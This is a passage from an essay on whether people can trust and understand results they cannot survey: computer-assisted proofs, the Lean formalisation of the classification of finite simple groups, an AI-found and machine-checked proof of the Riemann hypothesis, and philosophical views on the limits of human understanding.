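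This seems right about many bugs, but it doesn't solve the problem of errors that offset each other. Few conclusions about the climate depend on a single model, however. Physicists can explain why carbon dioxide warms the planet without using a model, and they can compare the models with temperature records. Lenhard and Winsberg's argument is stronger for a figure that only a model can supply, such as Beisbart's 0.44 metres of sea level rise.

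### Proofs that need a computer

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the 1850s. Appel and Haken's argument supposes that some maps need five colours, and considers one with as few countries as possible. It then has two steps:

1. Any such map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list. The list had more than 1,400 entries.
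2. No arrangement on the list can occur in such a map. If one did, a smaller map could replace it, and a four-colouring of the smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the original.

The results of the two steps contradict each other, so no map needs five colours. Appel and Haken did most of the first step by hand, over hundreds of pages. The second step took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat the calculation on paper.

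The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that it "can be looked over, reviewed, verified by a rational agent" (quoted in Habgood-Coote and Tanswell). He did not doubt the theorem, but he argued that mathematicians who accepted it had changed what they meant by "proof", because they now relied partly on a kind of experiment in which a machine had run and reported success.

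Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves his theorems in the usual way at first, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else, and the Martians start writing "Simon says" as a step in their own arguments. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form as appealing to Simon. The computer has better support because people have evidence that it is reliable.

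Tymoczko counted the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem as surveyable, even though it takes 255 pages. That proof is only one part of the classification of finite simple groups, and no individual can survey the whole. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell say that philosophers must therefore drop the requirement that proofs be surveyable, deny that anyone has proved the classification, or let a community do the surveying. They recommend the last option for those who want to keep the classification as a theorem.

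Even as a community, mathematicians had not read through the computer's work in the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, but people did understand the program. If a sceptic had pointed to one of the arrangements the computer checked, Appel or Haken could have explained what the computer tested and why passing the test would rule the arrangement out. The sceptic could then have written another program to test it again.

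In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, reported a significant error in the handwritten part too, and Appel and Haken fixed it. Another team published a simpler computer proof in 1997, with 633 arrangements, and by 2005 Georges Gonthier had checked the theorem in a proof assistant, a program like Lean.

Referees had more trouble checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for years. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. One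 of the editors told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

Hales had already begun a project called Flyspeck to check everything in proof assistants. According to Nie and colleagues, it took eleven years (2003 to 2014), about 20 work-years and roughly 500,000 lines of code.

Flyspeck removed most of the remaining doubt without making the calculations any easier to survey. Mathematicians were still relying on a machine, as Tymoczko could have said, but they now had to trust a small checking program that people can read and understand instead of gigabytes of specialised code.

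### A hundred parts at 99 percent

The referees' 99% applied to Hales's whole proof. The same figure would be much less comforting if it applied separately to each part of a long argument. Suppose a result has 100 parts, it needs all of them, and an expert vouches for each with 99% confidence. If errors in different parts are independent, the chance that every part is right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

So the argument probably contains an error, even though every expert has good reason to be confident. To be 99% sure of the whole, they would have to be about 99.99% sure of each part. With 500 parts, roughly the number of articles in the classification, and 99% confidence in each, the chance that all are right falls below 1%.

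The classification does contain errors, as this calculation predicts. In October 2026 Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, released a complete version of the proof in Lean. It runs to 43.1 million lines, and Axiom's staff produced it by directing dozens of AI agents for 24 days. Besides many slips such as misprints and errors in tables, they found 34 noteworthy places where they had to depart from the published record, but the theorem still held. The 37% figure is a poor guide to whether a conclusion is true, because real errors are not independent and most are not fatal.

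Errors in different parts are not independent, partly because the same people write many of the parts. Suppose ten mathematicians each wrote ten parts, and each had a 99% chance of getting all ten right and a 1% chance of getting all ten wrong. Any given part would still be 99% likely to be right, but the chance that all 100 were right would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. That chance would be 99% if all the risk came from a single assumption shared by every part. It could also be lower than the 37% that independent errors would give. If no two parts could be wrong at once, the 100 risks of 1% would add up to certainty that one part was wrong. A reader who knows that each part is 99% reliable can therefore conclude little about the whole without knowing how the errors are related.

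Errors in the classification do seem to cluster. Walter, whose 1969 paper Gorenstein could not follow, was notorious among group theorists for small mistakes. The most substantial problem that Axiom found concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the proof. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces the problem to an argument that Walter published in 1986. Clustering improves the odds that everything is right, but it also makes agreement less informative. Ten later papers that cite a flawed theorem add no support for it, just as Goldman's disciples add none for their teacher's views.

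The same episode shows that an error need not be fatal. One of Walter's claims is false for the group PSL₂(49), so his argument does not work. The Axiom team worked with Solomon and Richard Lyons, two veterans of the classification, to prove a new result that fills the gap, building on theory Solomon developed in 1976. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. If only one error in twenty were fatal, the 100-part argument would have about a 95% chance of containing no fatal error (0.9995^100), even if errors were independent.

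Group theorists had long defended the classification by calling most of its mistakes "local", meaning that experts could repair them with known methods and without changing the final list of groups. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that a sceptic could dismiss this label as convenient, since nobody has said exactly which errors count as local. The quasithin gap was hardly local. Group theorists also argued that so many people had approached the subject from different directions that somebody would have noticed a missing group. But John Thompson, perhaps the most important contributor, told a colleague who asked that there was "no chance" he could find a missing group himself, even if St Peter refused to let him into heaven without it.

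The sceptic was right to ask for more than this kind of reassurance, and the Lean proof provides it. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that the program checked every logical step, so no group is missing from the classification. But at 50 lines to a page, the code would fill more than 860,000 pages. The proof makes the theorem far more certain, but nobody is going to understand the classification by reading it.

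### Someone to answer for each part

When part of the classification came under suspicion in 2026, Solomon and Lyons could still help work out what Walter's argument was for, whether the rest of the proof needed it and what might replace it. The soil scientist can do the same for the flood plan. If a resident says that the ministry has overestimated how much water her fields absorb, he can give his reasons, or admit that she is right and help his colleagues work out what has to change.

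When understanding is divided among experts, someone can take responsibility for each part of a result only while those experts are alive and the parts are separate enough. The classification of finite simple groups came close to losing the people who understood it, and the parts of climate models are often not separate enough. Even when both conditions are met, there may be nobody who can explain why the parts together justify a decision based on them.

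When no human expert understands a result, a critic cannot get even a partial answer of this kind. The hospital ministry has no equivalent of the soil scientist. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 had none at first either, because no one could explain it. A proof assistant can confirm that a disputed step is valid, but only someone who understands the step can tell a critic what it is for.

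## The Riemann hypothesis proof that no one could explain

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had found the proof with its model, Claude, and published it only as computer code. Within a day mathematicians were confident that it was correct, but nobody could explain it from beginning to end, and Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered much of the mathematics.

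### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 have no factors except 1 and themselves. They follow no obvious pattern, but their average frequency is predictable. Near a large number n, about one number in every log n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/log n for every n from 2 to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in such predictions is always small. For primes up to a million, the error is less than about 550, and for primes up to x, the limit on the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of x.

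Bernhard Riemann put the idea in terms of the zeta function in 1859. When s is greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), a short introduction, explains that the extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½, so that they all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. A zero with real part 0.8 would lead to errors in the count of primes that grow roughly like x^0.8, which is much faster than the square root. An online database lists more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all of them on the line. But there are infinitely many, so no list could prove the hypothesis.

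### A proof with no explanation

Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of code for Lean, the proof assistant that others had used to check the unit distance proof and the classification of finite simple groups. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), volunteers found that the archive contained 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments explaining the code. Claude had also drafted a prose version, but Alpöge thought it unreadable and did not publish it.

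Alpöge did understand how the search had begun. He wanted to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method relies on polynomials that vanish several times at a point. For example, (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3, because the polynomial and its derivative are both zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what vanishing twice could mean for them. Claude suggested imitating repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which are ways of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Studying the primes up to X requires a chain of about √X lifts.

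After that, Claude had expertise that Alpöge mostly lacked. He wrote that he had little mastery of the kind of symmetric functions the later argument depends on. He paraphrased a summary by Claude for parts of his timeline of the discovery, and he warned readers that it might make no sense.

Earlier in 2026, Claude had proved a different result about the zeta function, and Anthropic took more time with that one. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied Claude's work to understand it, while Claude and another employee wrote the Lean version. In November, Alpöge released the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis proof before anyone, including him, understood the argument.

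The mathematician Terence Tao commented the same day in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. People could already read the first, on fluid flow. The paper for the second had a clear general strategy but still needed to be written up properly. Tao ranked the Riemann hypothesis result last and expected it to take some time to digest, though he noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.

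So on 20 November no one understood the grounds for the theorem, even though number theorists knew exactly what it stated and much of what would follow from it. Living mathematicians had also proved many of the older results that the argument uses. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But this was not a case of distributed understanding either, because most of the new steps had not been read by anyone.

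### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that kind. Suppose p is a proof of statement A, and f is a proof that A implies B. Lean treats f as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so f(p) is a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that f takes proofs of A and that p proves exactly A. A long proof contains an enormous number of steps like this, and the kernel can check each one without any information about what the statements mean or why anyone wanted to prove them.

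People rarely write all these steps themselves. They use "tactics", which are programs that search for the steps, or ask an AI system. Either may produce nonsense, but the kernel checks the finished steps and rejects any that break the rules, whether they came from a mathematician, a tactic or Claude.

Lean has three standard axioms, which it accepts without proof. One lets users treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. An author can cheat by adding an axiom, or by writing "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof. Anyone checking a proof therefore has Lean list every axiom the final theorem depends on.

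Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The table shows how people answered them for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Buzzard's question | What could go wrong | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The code might prove some easier theorem. | Experts in Lean and number theory read the statement. |
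| Does the code compile? | Files might be missing or contain errors. | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The author might have quietly redefined a term such as "zeta function". | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only the intended statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the kernel might let a false step through. | Several kernels by different authors checked the exported proof. |

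Lean's users had prepared for the third problem. In a December 2025 discussion, members of the Lean community (2025) wanted people to test Comparator, one of the two comparison programs, thoroughly before anyone needed it. One participant recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain for verified Lean proofs, others immediately thought of ways to cheat it.

### Certainty within a day

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks run over the next five hours. Lean's own kernel checked every file and rejected nothing. Three independently written kernels also accepted the proof. One, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. The third stopped at its step limit on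 five long calculations and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers could not process one definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own checks on 21 November. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. He and Sutherland both published their files so that others could repeat the work. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a large computer.

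That day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) stated in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that they had "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is the library of mathematics built by Lean users.) They explained how the proof had passed each of Buzzard's four tests, and looked forward to other mathematicians explaining its ideas. They were an unusual intermediary because they could answer any question about the checks but very few about the argument.

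Under Goldman's tests for choosing between experts, a novice would have had some reason for suspicion. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the day before the announcement, so Alpöge's employer had a financial interest in good news. He called the timing horrible and denied any commercial motive. Normally a novice would have to judge whether he was being honest despite that interest, but here it hardly mattered, because people with no stake in Anthropic could run the checks themselves.

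A more difficult worry is that Claude helped check the proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Claude also wrote the checker con-leche. If Claude had made the same mistake in the proof and in con-leche, con-leche's agreement would be no better evidence than the agreement of one of Goldman's disciples. But Lean's official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs had failed.

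The checkers could all fail together if the logic they share were faulty. To address this, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two checkers, including con-leche, that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. Nearly all of mathematics depends on the same assumption. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of "anything fishy" was about zero. It is hard to think of a traditional proof of comparable length that has been checked as strictly.

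### The lines that people had to read

Someone had to read only about twenty of the 17 million lines of code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two short files contain all of the release's claims, and the other 175,185 files only support them. A proof-checking kernel can confirm that those files prove the statement in the code, but it cannot check whether that statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

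The statement is that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, provided s is neither 1 nor a negative even number. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this by removing one condition at a time. If negative even numbers are allowed, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero of ζ and its real part is not ½.

David Loeffler left out the condition that s is not 1 when he first announced the definition, which he wrote with Michael Stoll. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this value were 0, then 1 would count as a zero off the line and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm, but noticing the problem required understanding both Lean and the zeta function.

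*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted the statement to suit their argument. Loeffler and Stoll also used the surrounding theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes, which gives some assurance that their definitions are correct.

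The release also proves a generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The statements about these functions were new with the release, so people had had less time to examine them. They cover only Dirichlet L-functions, although mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a broader claim.

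### Two weeks of explanation

Mathematicians began to work out the argument while the checks were still running. By the end of 20 November, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had an outline in three steps:

1. Take certain sums over the primes and subtract their expected values. For any small number ε, an arithmetic argument shows that the result up to x is at most x^(½ + 9ε), for every x in some stretch from Y to Y^(3/2). There are such stretches as far out as one likes.
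2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, these sums would break through that ceiling. So it has no such zero.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero s with another at 1 − s. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, and the previous step rules that out.

From this outline, an expert could see why the ceiling would imply the Riemann hypothesis, and the kernel had checked that implication separately. But hardly anyone could say why the ceiling holds. That part of the proof contains the chain of theta lifts and uses tools from several specialised branches of number theory.

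Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two other estimates that he proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. These hypotheses are gaps in the explanation and cast no doubt on the theorem, which the kernels had checked in full. They also show other mathematicians what still needs explaining.

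A written guide like this may not match the code it is supposed to explain. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the fluid-flow proof that OpenAI announced in September. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof, so the successful Lean check may be no evidence that the written proof is correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but anyone who writes one now has to make sure that it either follows the same argument as the Lean code or is valid independently.

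On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. He had produced it with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition has 300,000. At 50 lines to a page, the original would fill 340,000 pages and the compact edition about 1,500. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. Comparator confirmed that it proves the intended statements, and six kernels accepted it.

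Nobody could read 340,000 pages, though a specialist could conceivably read 1,500. Length is only part of the difficulty. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador had Claude sort the steps of Alpöge's proof by field, using a list of 35 fields of mathematics. The steps fell into 12 of them, more than for any of the four other proofs he mapped, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The sorting was automatic and rough, and Zador stresses that he is not a mathematician. But if the count is even roughly right, a reader would need to know several specialities that few people combine.

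Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof. They had known for ten days that the theorem was true, so most of them presumably came for an explanation.

The next day Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. It gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a simpler condition than the ceiling in the outline. Her condition concerns a weighted sum over "inert" primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. Among the numbers a + bi, for example, 3 is inert but 5 is not, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). She needs only an average of this sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, because even this sparse sample would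 reveal any zero to the right of the line.

Holtz also puts the remaining arithmetic estimate into a tidier form, but she says she does not derive the bound on one part of it. So in early December, mathematicians had a readable account of why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither Rubinstein nor Holtz had given a complete derivation of the estimate. Some people may have understood more than they had written down. On the published evidence, experts now understood an important part of the grounds, but the grounds as a whole were still a case of universal incomprehension.

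Mathematical institutions are moving more slowly than the computers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, but Huxiu notes that its rules require publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### What a proof is for

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should not be satisfied with the checks. For most of history, they say, people who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. They could then share those ideas with others, who used them to prove more. In their view, a proof has to be understandable and shareable to serve its purpose.

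De Toffoli and Duede's argument concerns justification as well as insight. They argue that a proof is special because it lets someone believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. Mathematicians trust each other in practice, but in principle each of them can check a proof alone. Many philosophers say that ordinary proofs, which are full of gaps, are reliable because people could turn them into complete formal ones, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to rethink that ideal, since a machine can check such a proof without anybody understanding it.

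The point about justification is the weaker half of their case. A mathematician who runs con-leche on her own computer no longer has to take Alpöge's word for anything. She still relies on the computer and on the people who wrote the checker, and Tymoczko would have said that she was relying on an experiment. But a mathematician who accepted the classification of finite simple groups before 2026 relied on about a hundred colleagues, some of whose papers even the referees could not follow. She could have checked all those papers only "in principle". She could check the Lean proof by hand in the same sense, because each step is elementary, although she would not live long enough to finish.

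Another proof announced on 20 November suggests that a readable proof can still be wrong. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also aimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

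A correct proof is useful even before anyone understands it. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Those results are now theorems. People already understood the arguments for them and lacked only a proof of the hypothesis.

One of these results concerns the sum of a number's divisors, written σ(n). Robin's inequality is σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n above 5,040, where γ is about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Mathematicians had long known that the inequality is true for all such n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that within two days of the release, somebody had obtained a checked proof of the inequality by combining Alpöge's code with an existing Lean proof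 of that equivalence, which did not require understanding why the hypothesis is true.

De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about insight. Sawin, for example, needed to understand the unit distance proof to improve on it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of professional values, likewise counts understanding as well as certainty among the things proofs provide. Zador reports that many mathematicians call proofs like Alpöge's sterile because they settle a question without teaching anyone why the answer is right.

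"Empty" still seems too strong, since the proof has already turned hundreds of conditional results into theorems. It also gives mathematicians an argument to study that they know is correct, so they can spend a year trying to explain Sernau's code without the risk, which readers of Masullo's draft faced, that the argument will fail. De Toffoli and Duede can fairly reply that people will gain the insight only after doing that work.

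### Why the hospital plan is harder

The Riemann hypothesis shows that people can be almost certain of a conclusion even when nobody understands its proof. To reach that certainty, number theorists had to know what the formal statement meant, and Lean experts had to know why the kernel's check could be trusted. Without that understanding, 17 million lines of code would have been no more persuasive than an unsupported claim from Claude.

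A few public decisions could rest almost directly on the theorem. Suppose a standards agency has to decide whether to approve encryption software that recognises primes by a method Gary Miller devised in 1976. The method runs a series of simple trials on a number n. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true for Dirichlet L-functions, every n that is not prime fails at least one of the trials up to 2(log n)². For a number of 300 digits, that means fewer than a million trials. The agency can now rely on this even if none of its staff can explain Alpöge's proof. It would still need someone who understands what the theorem states and can confirm that the software runs the right trials.

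The ministry that wants to close hospital wards has no comparable theorem to rely on. Mathematicians had agreed since 1859 on what the Riemann hypothesis meant, but people disagree about what makes one arrangement of wards better than another. Somebody would first have to choose a formula that weighs extra minutes in an ambulance against a shorter wait on arrival. A proof checker could then confirm that a plan scores highest under that formula, but not that the formula is fair.

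The plan also depends on facts about the world, whereas the Lean proof starts from three axioms and needs no data. The ministry has to predict how many people will fall ill in each town and how many nurses will accept a transfer. If the admission records are wrong, the ministry may close the wrong ward despite a flawless calculation, and a proof assistant would not detect the error.

Finally, the theorem does not impose anything on anyone. A number theorist who finds the proof unsatisfying loses little by waiting years for a better explanation. The doctor whose ward is closing next month does not have that time, and she may want to know why her patients should bear the burden even if she accepts that the ministry's calculation is correct.

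## Whether results beyond human understanding can be explained later

The doctor whose ward is closing next month cannot wait years for an explanation of the hospital plan, but it still matters whether anyone could ever give her one. When officials admit that the plan is beyond human understanding, they might mean any of these things:

- no human understands its grounds now;
- no human will understand them before the ward closes;
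- no human could ever understand them.

The ministry can find out whether anybody now understands the plan by asking the people most likely to. Whether anybody will understand it in time also depends on the deadline. Mathematicians could not explain the Riemann hypothesis proof on 20 November 2026, and by 2 December they could explain an important part of it. That is fast for mathematics, but it would have been too slow for a decision due on 1 December. The claim that nobody could ever understand a result is about the limits of the human mind, and it can't be proved by failed attempts to understand the result, however many there are.

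### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes this argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that this could be true in only two ways. If our brains lack speed or memory, we can make up the difference with tools, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something no tool could supply, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

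Deutsch filled in the reasoning about tools when Sam Harris interviewed him for the Waking Up podcast's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016). It has four steps:

1. An explanation is a kind of information.
2. The only way to process information is by computation.
3. Brains, like ordinary computers, are universal, meaning that with the right program and enough memory and time they can carry out any computation.
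4. People can extend their memory and speed with writing, computers and eventually brain implants.

Harris asked about an alien so intelligent that teaching us would be like teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch answered that the chicken does not have enough memory. He said a chimpanzee's brain probably could hold the knowledge needed to learn a language, if surgeons could implant it. If the alien's ideas took up a terabyte and a human brain held only a tenth of that, he added, people could in principle enlarge their brains.

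The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing something to understanding it. One participant in the online discussion says that with unlimited paper and time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still have nothing to say about the result. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan was in the same position after checking every calculation in her simulation. Another participant objects that Deutsch never equates the two, because he thinks explaining takes more than computing. That seems right, but then the universality of computation does not show that people can explain everything, and Deutsch has to rely on his charge that Rees appeals to the supernatural.

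If people need brain implants to understand a result, it is still beyond everyone alive today. A third participant accepts that an enhanced version of himself might understand anything, but doubts that this version could explain it to his present self. Humphreys, who insisted on asking what people can know in practice, would presumably find such explanations no more useful than a weather forecast that takes a million years to produce.

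### McGinn on closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that the human mind cannot understand everything. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, published in 1989, he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, but it might notice the events that atoms explain and remain puzzled by them forever.

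This is a good reply to Deutsch's charge. Electrons are no less natural because monkeys cannot think about them, so a person can believe that something has a natural explanation that humans will never grasp. Deutsch could still object that anyone can invent a realm beyond our understanding, and that there is no reason to believe in any particular one.

McGinn's example is the link between the brain and consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains why people have experiences. But looking inward shows a person only her experiences, not how they depend on her brain. He adds that people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. Someone born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes. A full theory of the bat's brain would seem to need a concept of that experience.

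Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, it does not follow that there are AI results humans can never understand. He admits that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also mentions that John Locke thought humans would never attain a true science of matter, and that Locke now looks wrong.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) objects that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might have the true theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bafflement, so at best it supports the second. Vlerick and Boudry give the example of quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture this, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how particles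 behave.

Physicists who do this understand quite a lot in the relevant sense, because they can apply the theory to new cases and spot a colleague's mistake. So the feeling that a result is bizarre is weak evidence that nobody understands it, and the feeling that an explanation is satisfying is not much stronger evidence that somebody does. Deutsch finds the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics compelling, but Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* asks whether something that convinces so few other physicists is really an explanation.

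Neither philosopher settles the question. No one has shown that humans can understand every explanation, or identified an AI result that they will never be able to understand.

### Proofs with no short version

A result might also be beyond every reader because of its length. A person can read only so many pages in a lifetime, and only finitely many proofs fit within that limit. But ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, so infinitely many of them have no proof that anyone could read. Most of those theorems would themselves take more than a lifetime to read. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced a more surprising result, which applies to short statements too.

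Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Consider this sentence:

*This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols.*

A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Gödel had shown how to turn such sentences into statements about numbers. Suppose this one had a proof with fewer than a googolplex symbols. The sentence would then be false, and one could prove this in Peano arithmetic by checking the short proof. The axioms would therefore prove both the sentence and its opposite. So if the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof, and the sentence is true.

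Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence, but only with a proof too long to fit in the universe. Such a proof could check all of the finitely many strings of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirm that none of them proves the sentence. The argument in the previous paragraph took only a few lines because it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger system can.

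Gödel's general theorem concerns a ladder of systems. Peano arithmetic is at the bottom, the next system can also reason about sets of numbers, the one above that about sets of sets, and so on. As Buss explains in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Gödel measured a proof by its number of steps. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows. Then there is a theorem that both a system and the next one up can prove, where

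- the higher system has a proof with some number of steps, k;
- the lower system has no proof with f(k) steps or fewer.

According to Cavagnetto's *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, Gödel gave no proof of this. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of his claim about steps almost sixty years later.

The theorem matters for anyone who hopes that an AI system will summarise a long proof. Gödel's short proofs rely on a stronger principle, which the reader has to accept, and are not condensed versions of the long ones. For a reader who accepts only the weaker axioms, no short proof exists. She could still get an outline of the long proof, but she would have to take the omitted steps on trust.

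There is no sign that the Riemann hypothesis is like this, and Gödel's sentence is artificial. The length of the first proof a machine finds is also a poor guide to the length of the shortest one. Sernau cut Alpöge's 17 million lines to 76,000 within five days without leaving Lean. The theorem does not apply directly to the ministry's plan for hospital wards, which is not a formal proof, but the plan could have a similar problem. If it is best only because of thousands of small differences in travel times and staffing, any explanation short enough to give the doctor will leave out most of what makes it best.

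### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's games

Chess lets researchers test whether people can learn from a machine that is much better than they are. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself to play without human games. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

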